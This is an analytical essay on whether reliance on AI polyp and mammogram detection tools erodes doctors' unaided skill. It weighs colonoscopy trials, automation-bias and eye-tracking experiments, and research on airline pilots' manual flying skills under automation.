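After CADe was removed, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been before it was introduced, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This change is not significant, but a small study can easily miss a real loss. The detection rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between the two proportions, √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂), is 1.94 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range from −4.9 to +2.7 points. This range excludes a lasting loss of six points, the size of the Polish fall, but not a loss of four points.

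A change in patient mix probably explains some of the 1.1 points. Surveillance patients, who have the most polyps, dropped from 11.4% of the experts' cases to 8.0%, while patients with symptoms rose from 61.2% to 68.0%. If detection rates in each category had stayed constant, the changes in the reasons for examination would have lowered the overall rate by about 0.6 points.

The range is too narrow because it was calculated as if the examinations were independent. Examinations by the same doctor resemble each other, and there were only six doctors, whose changes run from −7.6 to +13.4 points. If each doctor counts as a single observation, the average change is +0.5 points and the range widens to about −7 to +8. This calculation is also crude, since it gives Doctor E's 47 final examinations as much weight as Doctor A's 260, but it is better suited to estimating what would happen to other doctors.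 The trial is fairly good evidence that these six doctors, taken together, did not suffer a lasting six-point loss, but weak evidence about whether other doctors would.

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in bowel cancer detection, contrasts the Polish and Norwegian results and calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. That is too strong, because a true odds ratio of about 0.8 would be compatible with both studies. The Polish ratio was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89, and a rough test of the difference between the two ratios gives a p-value of about 0.07. The studies also measured different things, which could hide a loss of skill in Norway.

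The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps under 5 mm. If doctors accustomed to CADe mainly miss polyps this small, ADR would fall while the Norwegian measure stayed level. The stable number of advanced adenomas in Poland is consistent with this. The Norwegian measure has the advantage of including sessile serrated lesions, which the Polish ADR left out, and of concentrating on polyps that are more likely to matter, but it relies on doctors judging size by eye.

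Timing is a more basic difference. The Norwegian doctors did their later unaided examinations after the software had gone, not between days of using it. A habit of waiting for the software's box to appear might persist from one day to the next but disappear after a month without it. The Norwegian trial therefore tests for a lasting loss and has little bearing on a loss that exists only while doctors keep using the tool.

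The experts may also never have relied on the software. It did not improve their detection rate (26.7% with it, 28.3% before), and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that some were reluctant to make good use of it. Some of the doctors found the alert sound disturbing. If the experts ignored the software, they would have had no reliance on it to unlearn when it was removed. This doubt applies less strongly to Poland, where detection was somewhat higher on AI days, though perhaps only by chance.

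The Norwegian experts each did about 180 colonoscopies with CADe, while the Polish doctors did perhaps 50, because the suspension had taken away most of their screening work. If skill loss depended on the amount of use, the Norwegians should have lost more, so a lack of exposure does not explain the Norwegian result.

Learning over time could also hide a loss. The less experienced doctors' examinations after removal came on average 17 months later than those before CADe, and doctors at that stage usually improve. An unchanged rate might mean that new experience had made up for some loss of skill. Three of these seven doctors also did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. For the experts the gap was about ten months, and a doctor with more than 1,000 colonoscopies has less to learn. But all of them had agreed to take part in a study of their own detection rates, and may have searched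 more carefully for that reason. The Polish researchers used old records, so their doctors had less reason to take extra care.

### Three years of alternating rooms in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) examines a situation closer to the Polish one. From January 2021 to December 2023, a Japanese centre had CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided its patients equally between the two kinds of room. The doctors therefore performed examinations without the software during the same period in which they used it for other examinations. Of 18,962 patients, the researchers excluded 13,245, for reasons such as known polyps, inflammatory bowel disease or a novice doctor. They then matched patients examined with CADe to patients with similar recorded characteristics examined without it, which left 2,356 in each group. The *Author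 commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53.

Okumura and colleagues divided the doctors into high detectors, whose adenoma detection rate had been at least 25% before computer-aided detection (CADe) was introduced, and low detectors. They tracked each group with cumulative summation, a running score that rises or falls after each examination depending on whether the doctor finds an adenoma. A change in the score's slope indicates a change in performance. Both groups improved when using CADe. In examinations without it, the high detectors also improved and the low detectors' performance did not change. The researchers conclude that unaided detection did not decline.

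Regression to the mean makes the high detectors' result more impressive. Some of them will have been in that group through luck, so their later rates should have fallen slightly, but they rose instead. The low detectors' rates should have risen even without any change in skill, so they could have lost a little skill even though their rates stayed flat.

The journal's editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study the "first robust evidence" that long-term use of CADe does not deskill endoscopists, provided that trials at several centres confirm it. It also notes that the research team included developers of the system. It wrongly describes the fall in detection in the Polish study as especially marked among less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 doctors in that study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

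"Robust" is too strong for other reasons too. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary practice, and the centre had no comparison group of doctors who never used CADe. If doctors would have improved by five points without the software but improved by only two with it, the graph would still show progress even though the software had reduced their improvement by three points. The matched comparison also includes only about 44 examinations per doctor with CADe and 44 without it over the whole period, although the doctors will have done many more on the excluded patients.

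*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal, reports that in the Japanese data doctors found significantly more adenomas of 6 mm and over in the rooms without CADe, and more than twice as many invasive cancers (p = 0.001). The letter suggests that the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, the doctors' unaided work looks good partly because it is being compared with work that the software made worse.

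But invasive cancers are usually conspicuous, and CADe's green boxes are unlikely to have made experienced doctors overlook half of them. It is more likely that the rooms without CADe received sicker patients. The centre did not randomise patients, and matching can balance only recorded characteristics. A steady surplus of sicker patients would raise unaided detection throughout the three years without hiding a decline, but a growing surplus could hide one. The published abstract gives no year-by-year figures for cancers or advanced adenomas in the two kinds of room.

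## Whether experts lose the ability or search less carefully

If the Polish doctors really did get worse at finding adenomas on their own, they may have lost some of their ability to recognise an adenoma, kept the ability but searched with less effort, or moved their attention to other parts of the examination because the software was looking for adenomas. Hospitals need to know which, because a doctor who has lost the ability has to relearn it, while one who is searching with less effort may only need a reminder.

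### What each explanation predicts

An expert who stops practising should gradually lose her ability to detect errors. Telling her about the loss would help little, because she still wouldn't recognise the errors she used to catch. She would have to practise to regain the ability.

Effort can drop as soon as a doctor trusts the tool, perhaps within a day. It should recover soon after she stops expecting help, and sooner if she is warned. But the fall in detection in the Polish study occurred on days when the software was off, so doctors had no reason to expect its help. Reduced effort explains the result only if doctors carried over a habit of searching less carefully from the days with AI.

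Reallocation should take longer to develop than carelessness, because doctors first have to learn what the tool does reliably. Reallocation is also the only explanation that predicts doctors will get better at something else.

| Explanation | Likely onset | Once the tool is gone | Effect of a warning | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost ability | Months or years | Returns with practice | Small | Misses adenomas in plain view even when trying hard |
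| Less effort | Hours to weeks | Returns within days or weeks | Large | Hurried withdrawal, less lining inspected, narrower gaze |
| Attention moved elsewhere | Weeks to months | Returns when the doctor redirects attention | Large if it names the neglected part | Better results in another part of the work |

These timings are rough expectations, and real cases may be mixed. Omer Ahmad, who wrote the journal's editorial on the Polish study, suggested a mixed case in Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, a news article on AI and doctors' skills. He said that after months of relying on an assistant, doctors may have lost the mental stamina to examine each image closely. This would be a loss of ability that looks like a lack of effort. Such a doctor could search more carefully after a warning and still tire halfway through the day's list.

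In the Norwegian trial, experts' detection rate after the software was removed was close to their starting rate. This result fits reduced effort better than lost ability, but it fits equally well with no effect.

### How much practice the Polish doctors lost

Disuse is a weak explanation of the Polish result, because the doctors' unaided practice fell by only about 18%. Budzyń and colleagues counted 795 diagnostic colonoscopies done without AI in the earlier period and 648, out of 1,382, in the later one.

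Taking two and a half weeks' holiday in a three-month period cuts a doctor's practice by about 18%. If a cut of that size could lower the adenoma detection rate (ADR) by 21% of its starting value, experienced doctors would return from an ordinary summer holiday with an ADR about a fifth lower. The Polish doctors had no such break, because their days without AI alternated with days with it.

The 18% figure could be too high or too low. It leaves out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the software arrived. If 47% of those 400 were unaided, as in the rest of the period, the later unaided total rises to about 836, slightly more than before. But the autumn count may be only a sample of the clinics' examinations, and it leaves out screening, which stopped in January. If each doctor's total workload stayed the same and the software ran on half the days, unaided practice would have halved,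 which is like working part-time for three months. Even this seems too little to reduce detection by a fifth in someone with 27 years' experience.

Disuse may well damage the skill over longer periods. In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite airline pilots whose manual flying suffered under heavy automation. The same process is unlikely to have occurred in Poland, because the study period lasted only months and included a lot of unaided work.

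Doctors can develop a new habit much faster than they forget an old skill, and they may have picked one up on days with AI. In an experiment reported in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (Troya, Fitting and colleagues, 2022), the software drew a box around a polyp a median of 1.16 seconds after it appeared, while people working alone took 2.97 seconds to report one. The box usually comes first, so a doctor using the software gets more practice at checking boxes and less at noticing polyps unprompted. The research on attention would mainly need to show whether this habit persists when the software is off.

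### Where endoscopists look

Troya and colleagues showed 29 short colonoscopy videos to 11 experienced and 10 novice participants while recording their eye movements. Each person watched the videos once with the software's boxes and once without, three weeks apart, and knew which to expect. With the boxes on, the median distance their eyes travelled fell from 249 to 233 cm, about 6%. In the 12 videos without a polyp, it fell from 369 to 330 cm, about 11%. Troya and colleagues suggest that people kept their gaze still because they were waiting for a box. In their letter on the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov went further and described endoscopists as looking for AI markings instead of polyps.

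A simpler explanation is that the software's boxes may have held participants' gaze after appearing, without anyone having waited for them. The researchers had chosen the 12 videos without a polyp because the software raised a false alarm in each, and participants looked at the false boxes for 44% of the time these were on screen. The narrower gaze also did no measurable harm to detection. Participants found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps with or without the software, though a test this easy could hardly have revealed a loss. Their false alarms did increase, from a median of four without the software to six with it.

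Participants made these eye movements while the AI was on. The experiment also weakly tests whether the effects carry over, because some participants used the software first and worked without it three weeks later. Their reaction times showed no sign of carry-over. But a single session of 29 videos is far less exposure than the Polish doctors had, and any habit the participants formed had three weeks to wear off.

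Where endoscopists look matters more to ADR than Troya's small differences might suggest. The review *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy* reports that experienced endoscopists, and those who find more lesions, look more towards the edges of the screen and of the bowel. This is only a correlation, but *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, from the American Gastroenterological Association, describes a trial that comes closer to showing cause and effect. Eighteen endoscopists examined some patients with a system that tracked the endoscopists' gaze and guided it towards the outer parts of the screen. ADR was 53.3% with the guidance and 39.2% without it.

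If a change in where doctors look can raise ADR by 14 points, the opposite change could plausibly lower it by six. The trial also resembles the Polish study in that doctors detected advanced adenomas at similar rates with and without guidance. Observation time hardly differed either (8.4 minutes against 8), so the withdrawal times missing from the Polish study might have looked normal even if its doctors had been searching less widely.

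### Mammogram readers and the safety net

Breast radiology allows more controlled experiments because researchers can show many people the same X-ray images. Johan Hulleman's "safety-net effect" comes from this field. In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) had people search 100 synthetic images for clusters of tiny calcium deposits. In one condition, they searched alone and then again with the software's prompts. In the other, they had no software. People expecting prompts covered less of the image in their first search.

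The 52 participants were neither experts nor practising doctors, so the experiment provides limited evidence about experts. They searched less of the image with the software than without it, but did not miss significantly more of the targets it failed to mark (p = 0.38). If endoscopists adjusted in the same way, they would search fully when the AI was off, and the fall in detection in the Polish study would need another explanation.

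In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged the same 60 mammograms twice, first alone and six weeks later with AI. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, or from about ten cancers detected to five or six.

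Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the readers' visual search contracted. The difference in the eye-tracking figures in Taib's conference abstract is too small to support that claim. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, a drop of 6%, while their sensitivity dropped by 45%. Unless they happened to skip the places where the cancers were, many of them probably looked at the cancer and judged it harmless because the software hadn't flagged it.

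Another result complicates this account. On the 14 images where the AI raised a false alarm, the readers were right more often with the AI than without it (39% against 21%). If they had followed the software, they would have been wrong more often. They may have become more reluctant to report cancer in the second round, which would lower both their sensitivity and their rate of false alarms. Because every reader first saw the images without the AI, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the AI from that of seeing them again.

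Wrong suggestions have a large effect too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They had help from what they believed was a new AI product. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment with brain scans, in which false alarms swayed inexperienced readers but did not change the ratings of very experienced ones.

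Taib, Dratsch and the aneurysm study all measured people with the AI on, and Du-Crow's participants searched more narrowly while they were expecting prompts. None of these experiments shows a loss of unaided detection. They do partly answer Hulleman's objection that three months is too short to lose a skill built over decades, because Dratsch's experts made far more errors within a single session, too short a time to lose their skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A general tendency to accept advice can therefore produce large errors without any loss of ability.

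The most direct test would be a study that measures radiologists' unaided reading before a hospital introduces AI and again some months later. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a search of four databases up to August 2026 that found no such study. The search missed the Norwegian and Japanese colonoscopy studies, so it may also have missed a radiology study.

Such a study could also test disuse better than colonoscopy studies can. In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that the same review describes, AI support cut screen readings by 44%. Unless radiologists use the time saved to read other mammograms, they get less practice, whereas endoscopists using CADe still perform every examination.

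### Whether a warning helps

If people search badly because they rely on the tool, a warning that it makes mistakes should help. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested this in three experiments, each with 40 people from the University of Warwick who had no earlier training in reading mammograms. The participants learned to recognise a few example tumours, then searched for them in mammograms where a red box sometimes marked the right spot and sometimes the wrong one.

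In the first experiment, the researchers told half the participants that the boxes help people find cancers and the other half that the boxes could cause them to miss one. This mild warning made no difference. In the second experiment, they told one group to use the boxes. They told the other group that the boxes were often incorrect and added, "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". The warned group missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place (p = 0.04) and raised fewer false alarms. They still benefited from correct boxes, apparently because a red box is hard to ignore even when people are told to.

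Cancers appeared in half the images in these two experiments. In the third, they appeared in a tenth, which is closer to real screening but still far above the five or six cancers that radiologists find per 1,000 women screened. The strong warning again reduced false alarms, but it no longer reduced missed cancers. The result for missed cancers is especially relevant here because the Polish study is about missed lesions.

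The comparison may also overstate the warning's effect, because the other group had explicit instructions to rely on the boxes. The students in the second experiment spent less than two seconds per image on average, while professional readers in the Taib study took 25 seconds when there were no prompts, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

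Evidence from doctors is less encouraging. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. Half of them received language model advice that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the half who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the problem without eliminating it. Dratsch suggested to Imaging Technology News (2023) that making people feel accountable for their own decisions could reduce the bias.

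In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite Kunar and Watson's work as a sign that psychological nudges might restore critical thinking. This is plausible while the tool is on, but none of these studies warned experts and then measured them with the tool off. They therefore can't show whether the Polish doctors would have recovered if told that their detection rate was falling.

### The case for reallocation

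Van de Sande and colleagues stress that skill reallocation, unlike automation bias, develops over a long time, and they compare it to the effects of calculators and autopilots. They think the Polish study shows that it is already happening with AI.

The study can't show that, because it didn't record where the doctors' attention went. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), an eye-tracking study of 12 breast radiologists, provides better support. Hall (2025) reports that with AI on, the radiologists looked longer at suspicious areas and distinguished cancers from healthy tissue slightly better, with no significant change in reading time. They also didn't cover less of the image, according to *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*. The radiologists shifted their attention without an obvious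 drawback, but this study too looked at people while they were using the tool.

The Polish figures allow a rough test. The clinics had AI on some days and not on others in the same months, so differences between autumn and winter patients don't affect the gap between days with AI and days without it. The doctor in the earlier example brings 80% of adenomas into view and recognises 80% of those alone, or 95% with the software. The table shows what happens if her unaided detection falls by about a fifth for different reasons.

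| What changes | Brought into view | Recognised alone | Found alone | Found with software | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% | 64% | 76% | 1.19 |
| She notices or recognises less | 80% | 63% | 50% | 76% | 1.51 |
| She exposes less of the lining | 63% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 1.19 |
| She moves her effort from scanning the screen to exposing the lining | 90% | 56% | 50% | 86% | 1.70 |

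In Poland, ADR on AI days was 1.13 times the rate on other days, with a 95% interval of about 0.94 to 1.37. That is close to the ratio expected if the doctors exposed less of the lining, or if they hadn't changed and the patients had fewer adenomas. It is well below the ratio expected from the kind of reallocation van de Sande and colleagues describe. It is also evidence against Romańczyk's idea that doctors were waiting for the green box, at least as the whole explanation, because on AI days the box would have marked most of the adenomas they overlooked, making the ratio higher.

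The test depends on how much the software helps a doctor whose skill is intact, and nobody measured that at these clinics. The first row's ratio is close to the average in randomised trials, where ADR with CADe was about 1.22 times the rate without it. If the software helped less than that in Poland, a ratio of 1.13 could still reflect some loss of recognition. A doctor who had become worse at recognising adenomas might also dismiss the software's correct boxes, which would narrow the gap between days with and without the software.

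### Whether the loss matters

Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, thinks the big question about the Polish result is whether it matters. He told Rosenbluth that new technology often makes old skills obsolete without doing harm. Doctors with stethoscopes, for example, no longer need to examine the heart and lungs as doctors did in the 18th century.

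Ahmad answered that people need to supervise AI for as long as it is in use. Its performance can change as the world around it changes. Something as minor as different ceiling lights can make its output completely wrong, and a doctor who has lost the skill has no way to notice.

How much this harms patients depends on how often the tool fails. Suppose AI misses 10% of cancers and readers become 32 percentage points worse at finding those, as in the Taib experiment. They would need to become only 3.6 points better at finding the other 90% to keep overall detection the same. MASAI suggests that screening programmes can do better than that. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard reading, and cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI. Screening can therefore improve while the tool works, even if readers become worse at finding the cancers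 it misses.

That reassurance doesn't hold when the tool is unavailable. Wachter himself pointed out that many hospitals still don't have AI, so a doctor who is used to it may take a job where she has to work without it. He also doubted that individual doctors would notice a change in their own skill, even one that is obvious in the records of thousands of procedures.

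## Which skills fade in airline pilots who rely on automation

Both sides of the dispute over the Polish study cite airline pilots, one as an example of lost skill and the other of skill reallocation. In tests with the automation off, pilots who seldom fly by hand steer less smoothly, and many have more serious trouble keeping track of where they are and what comes next. Noticing a faulty instrument is the pilot's task most like finding an adenoma, and that skill seems to hold up better than summaries of the research suggest.

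### Steering the aircraft and following the flight

An airliner's autopilot moves the controls and its autothrottle sets the engine power. The flight director shows a pilot flying by hand which way to steer, and the flight management computer follows the planned route. Another system monitors the instruments and warns of failures. Without these systems, pilots need hand-eye skills to read the instruments and move the controls, and cognitive skills to work out where the aircraft is, what to do next and whether the readings make sense.

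Pilots can fail at flying by hand or at noticing what the automation is doing. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) describes an Airbus A321 whose pilots chose to fly an approach to East Midlands airport by hand. The pilot at the controls couldn't hold a steady approach and let the speed drop too far, and the tail hit the runway. Flight Safety Foundation describes a China Airlines accident in which the first officer accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. The crew then engaged the autopilot and didn't recognise that it was trimming the nose upwards.

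A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer suggested that cognitive skills fade sooner than hand-eye skills. The researchers trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots retained their hand-eye skills well if they had learned them thoroughly, but they became significantly worse at recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations. These pilots had stopped flying altogether, though, whereas airline pilots keep flying with much of the work automated.

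### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator and varied which automation they could use. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours. A second pilot working with the researchers did routine tasks on request but never pointed out a problem.

All 16 pilots had learned to fly on "raw data", meaning the basic instruments with no autopilot or flight director. Only two still practised this even sometimes, but most of the group's flying was sound. While arriving at the airport on raw data, the pilots strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 7 of 48 cases, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, and the difference was not statistically significant. They had more trouble during the missed approach, the busy climb after abandoning a landing.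 They missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flying conditions and 2 of 32 in the other.

The pilots did worse at navigation. The researchers took away the flight management computer and had them navigate by radio beacons, a skill none of them still practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so they evidently remembered how the equipment worked. But four pilots read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by at least two nautical miles, three went below the minimum altitude, and six didn't fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot made none of the navigation errors.

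Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures. The altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, the heading indicator pointed the wrong way, and a blockage made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
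| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| Airspeed | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

The pilots noticed something wrong in 47 of 48 cases, so the article's abstract is misleading when it lists recognising instrument failures among the tasks that gave them frequent and significant problems. Many of the pilots failed to follow up on what they had noticed. All five who didn't check the other altimeters flew to the wrong altitude, and so did seven of the 11 who did check. When the airspeed readings failed, half the pilots set off the stall warning four times or more.

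Pilots' ability to notice that an instrument is wrong is more relevant to detection skill in other fields than their steering is, because finding an adenoma or a flaw in an experiment also requires picking out something abnormal when most things look normal. After years of automated flying, the pilots were still almost perfect at noticing instrument errors.

The test was easy, though, because each fault affected an instrument that the pilot was using at that moment, and people in a simulator tend to expect faults. A small, flat adenoma is much harder to notice. The scores were so close to perfect that a modest loss of skill wouldn't have shown up. The pilots also believed that the warning system was working, so the test measured automation bias, in this case whether they would assume that no warning meant no fault. They mostly did not, unlike many of the mammogram readers tested by Taib and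 colleagues.

### Wandering minds

Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots might keep their cognitive skills by closely following what the automation does. To test this, an experimenter asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Their thoughts had strayed from the flight 20% of the time when the flight management computer was navigating and 5% of the time when it was not.

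Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings after the airspeed failure (0.76). These figures are rough because there were only 16 pilots. The 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.09 to 0.83.

The researchers concluded that pilots who think about other things while the automation flies may lose the skills it replaces. The correlations fit that conclusion, but they would also appear if some pilots made more mistakes because they were less attentive, that day or in general. Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group who had flown without automation. As with the Polish doctors, the data don't show whether the pilots had lost an ability or had formed a habit of paying less attention.

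### Recent practice compared with career experience

Other researchers have asked whether long experience protects pilots who rarely fly by hand. Ebbatson tested 66 pilots from one short-haul airline in a Boeing 737 simulator. They had to fly an approach in cloud with one engine out and a shifting crosswind, without autopilot, flight director or autothrottle, and then abandon the landing. An examiner rated 78% of the pilots as good and 22% as tolerable but weak. A second examiner independently rated 16 of the flights and almost always agreed.

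Pilots who had flown more manual approaches in the past month held their airspeed more steadily (a correlation of −0.44 with speed variation). Recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the differences between pilots in airspeed control, while total flying hours did not predict any aspect of performance. Poor airspeed control is a common factor in accidents that investigators attribute to poor manual flying.

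The thesis concludes that recent practice matters more than total manual flying over a career, but its statistics don't show this clearly. Of its 74 performance measures, such as how accurately the pilots followed the approach path and how hard they worked the controls, 12 were significantly linked to recent practice and six to career hours on less automated aircraft. But the p-values for recent practice match one-sided tests, which look for an effect in only one direction and are easier to pass, while those for career hours match two-sided tests. With two-sided tests, only five of the links to recent practice would be significant, and chance alone would produce about four among 74 measures. The evidence for recent practice therefore comes mainly from airspeed.

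Pilots also have some choice about how often they fly by hand. Some of the pilots Ebbatson interviewed called this a "catch 22", because turning the automation off risks an error and leaving it on risks losing the skill. If confident, capable pilots turn it off more often, they will have more recent practice and better scores even if the practice doesn't improve their skill.

Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) is stronger evidence on this point. It tested 126 randomly selected airline captains and first officers on a raw-data approach. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and a pilot's fleet predicted accuracy better than any other factor. The paper concludes that recent practice matters significantly more than total experience, experience on the aircraft type or time since flight school.

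A pilot's preference for hand-flying has less influence on which fleet they fly in, so the objection about confident pilots is weaker when comparing fleets. But the fleets may differ in other ways, such as pilot age and aircraft size. Long-haul pilots also fly less often. Ebbatson notes that they may make only six or eight flights a month and are not at the controls for all of them, while the short-haul pilots he tested typically flew four or more a day. The gap between fleets could come mostly from long-haul pilots making fewer landings of any kind, rather than from automation.

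### Whether steering really lasts longer

Ebbatson found that steering gets worse without recent practice, as did Haslbeck and Hoermann, while Casner and colleagues found it largely intact. The results probably differ because the studies measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as straying by more than 10 knots or 300 feet, so a pilot could become noticeably rougher at steering and still stay within their limits. Ebbatson measured small variations in speed and control movements, and Haslbeck and Hoermann measured deviations from the approach path.

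The evidence that cognitive skills fade more than steering skills is also weaker than it looks. Casner's pilots made more errors in navigation than in steering, but the two tests were not equally hard. The navigation test used radio beacons, which none of the pilots still practised using, while 11 of the 16 at least sometimes steered by hand with the flight director on. The higher error rate in navigation doesn't show that this skill faded more, unless the pilots were once equally good at both. According to Halldale's *CAT Leader Forum Skills Decay*, a report on workshops with airline training managers, scientists don't agree on whether manual skills fade faster than cognitive ones.

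EASA's *Safety Issue Report* (2021), from the European Union's aviation regulator, gives a more detailed rule. The more steps a procedure has, the more easily skill at it fades. Skill at continuous tasks that combine many abilities lasts better if the person has practised them thoroughly, and less experienced people lose manual skills more easily. This fits Casner's results, since navigating by beacons is a series of separate steps and steering is continuous. By the same rule, an experienced endoscopist's skill at searching the bowel should fade slowly, because the task is continuous and very well practised. This is another reason to doubt that the Polish doctors lost their ability in three months, although EASA's rule concerns tasks in general and nobody has tested it on visual search.

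### Pilots who stopped flying

The COVID-19 pandemic grounded many pilots, which let researchers study what happens when experienced crews stop practising. Fortune (2021) reports that Rajee Olaganathan of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University searched a database of safety reports for incidents linked to a lack of pilot proficiency. She found one in the eight months before March 2020 and ten in the next eight months, all involving landings. A split that uneven would be unlikely if nothing had changed, especially since pilots were flying less in the second period. But pilots who knew they were out of practice may also have been more likely to report an untidy landing and blame it on lack of practice.

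Training managers were fairly relaxed about experienced crews. According to Halldale's report, a few weeks or even months away won't cause a problem for a very experienced pilot with good handling skills, and less than one full simulator session will correct any decline. This is professional opinion about aircraft handling, which may recover sooner than other skills.

The most detailed recent study, a report for the US regulator titled *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), tested the cognitive skills of 24 airline pilots on a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Eight were current, eight had been away from flying for 6 to 12 months, and eight for 12 to 24 months. The researchers paused the flight at set points to ask the pilots what they were thinking, and analysed the answers along with video and flight data.

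Pilots who had been away remembered how aircraft fly, what a normal flight looks like and the local conditions at both airports. They had more trouble with the automation. Many knew what information they wanted but not which page of the flight computer showed it, and some chose the wrong autopilot mode. Those away for one to two years were also slightly slower to gather information and make estimates, such as whether the aircraft would meet the next altitude limit. Even so, all 24 landed from stable approaches.

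Eleven of the pilots who had been away came back about five months later. Four let other tasks distract them from monitoring the descent and had to take extra measures to stay on the path. Two forgot to arm the system that captures the landing beam, and one of them flew through the beam without noticing until air traffic control called.

These lapses in noticing bear more directly on detection than steering errors do. But the study had only eight pilots per group and no baseline from before the pilots stopped flying, and many of the weaknesses were unrelated to time away. For example, half of the 24 pilots entered a holding pattern incorrectly, with no difference between the groups. Lubold and colleagues also left out system failures, so they did not repeat Casner's most relevant test.

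Pilots sometimes misjudged their own performance. Some described doing things that the recordings showed they had not done. One pilot who had been away for more than a year realised that he or she "had the comfort and confidence but not the performance".

### What pilots can and cannot show about doctors

The pilot studies support the general idea that experts do worse at tasks they have stopped practising, but they offer much less support for a loss within three months. Casner's pilots had flown about 73% of their hours, or roughly 13,000 hours, in aircraft with a flight management computer. At their recent rate of flying, that is about 21 years, whereas the Polish doctors had used AI for only a few months.

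Ebbatson's finding about the past month may reflect a habit of several years, because a pilot who flew by hand often last month probably did so in earlier months too. The finding therefore doesn't establish that the skill fades within weeks. To measure how fast it fades, researchers would have to test the same pilots repeatedly. Ebbatson proposed doing this as pilots moved from less automated aircraft to highly automated ones, but warned that it would be expensive and that some pilots would drop out.

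Pilots also lose more practice than endoscopists do, because the autopilot takes over the controls altogether. The closest parallel to an endoscopist using CADe is a pilot who monitors instruments while a warning system monitors them too. Of the studies described here, only Casner's tested instrument monitoring, and only with faults that nearly every pilot noticed.

All these experiments took place in simulators, where pilots know that someone is watching and that no one can get hurt. This could make them more or less careful than on a routine flight. Ebbatson cites a real emergency in 2008, when a computer fault suddenly pitched an Airbus A330 nose-down and the crew disconnected the autopilot and recovered by hand. The recovery shows that pilots of highly automated aircraft can keep the skill, though one case doesn't show how most crews would cope.

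### The regulators' response

In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (SAFO 13002). The alert is advisory, and under the notice on its front page, airlines may choose another measure if it would be as effective. According to NBAA (2013), the American business-aviation association, the alert recommends that pilots turn off the autopilot and fly by hand when their workload is low, including at cruising altitude in some airspace. It also recommends that operators promote manual flying where appropriate. EASA, the European regulator, published a bulletin on manual flying the same year.

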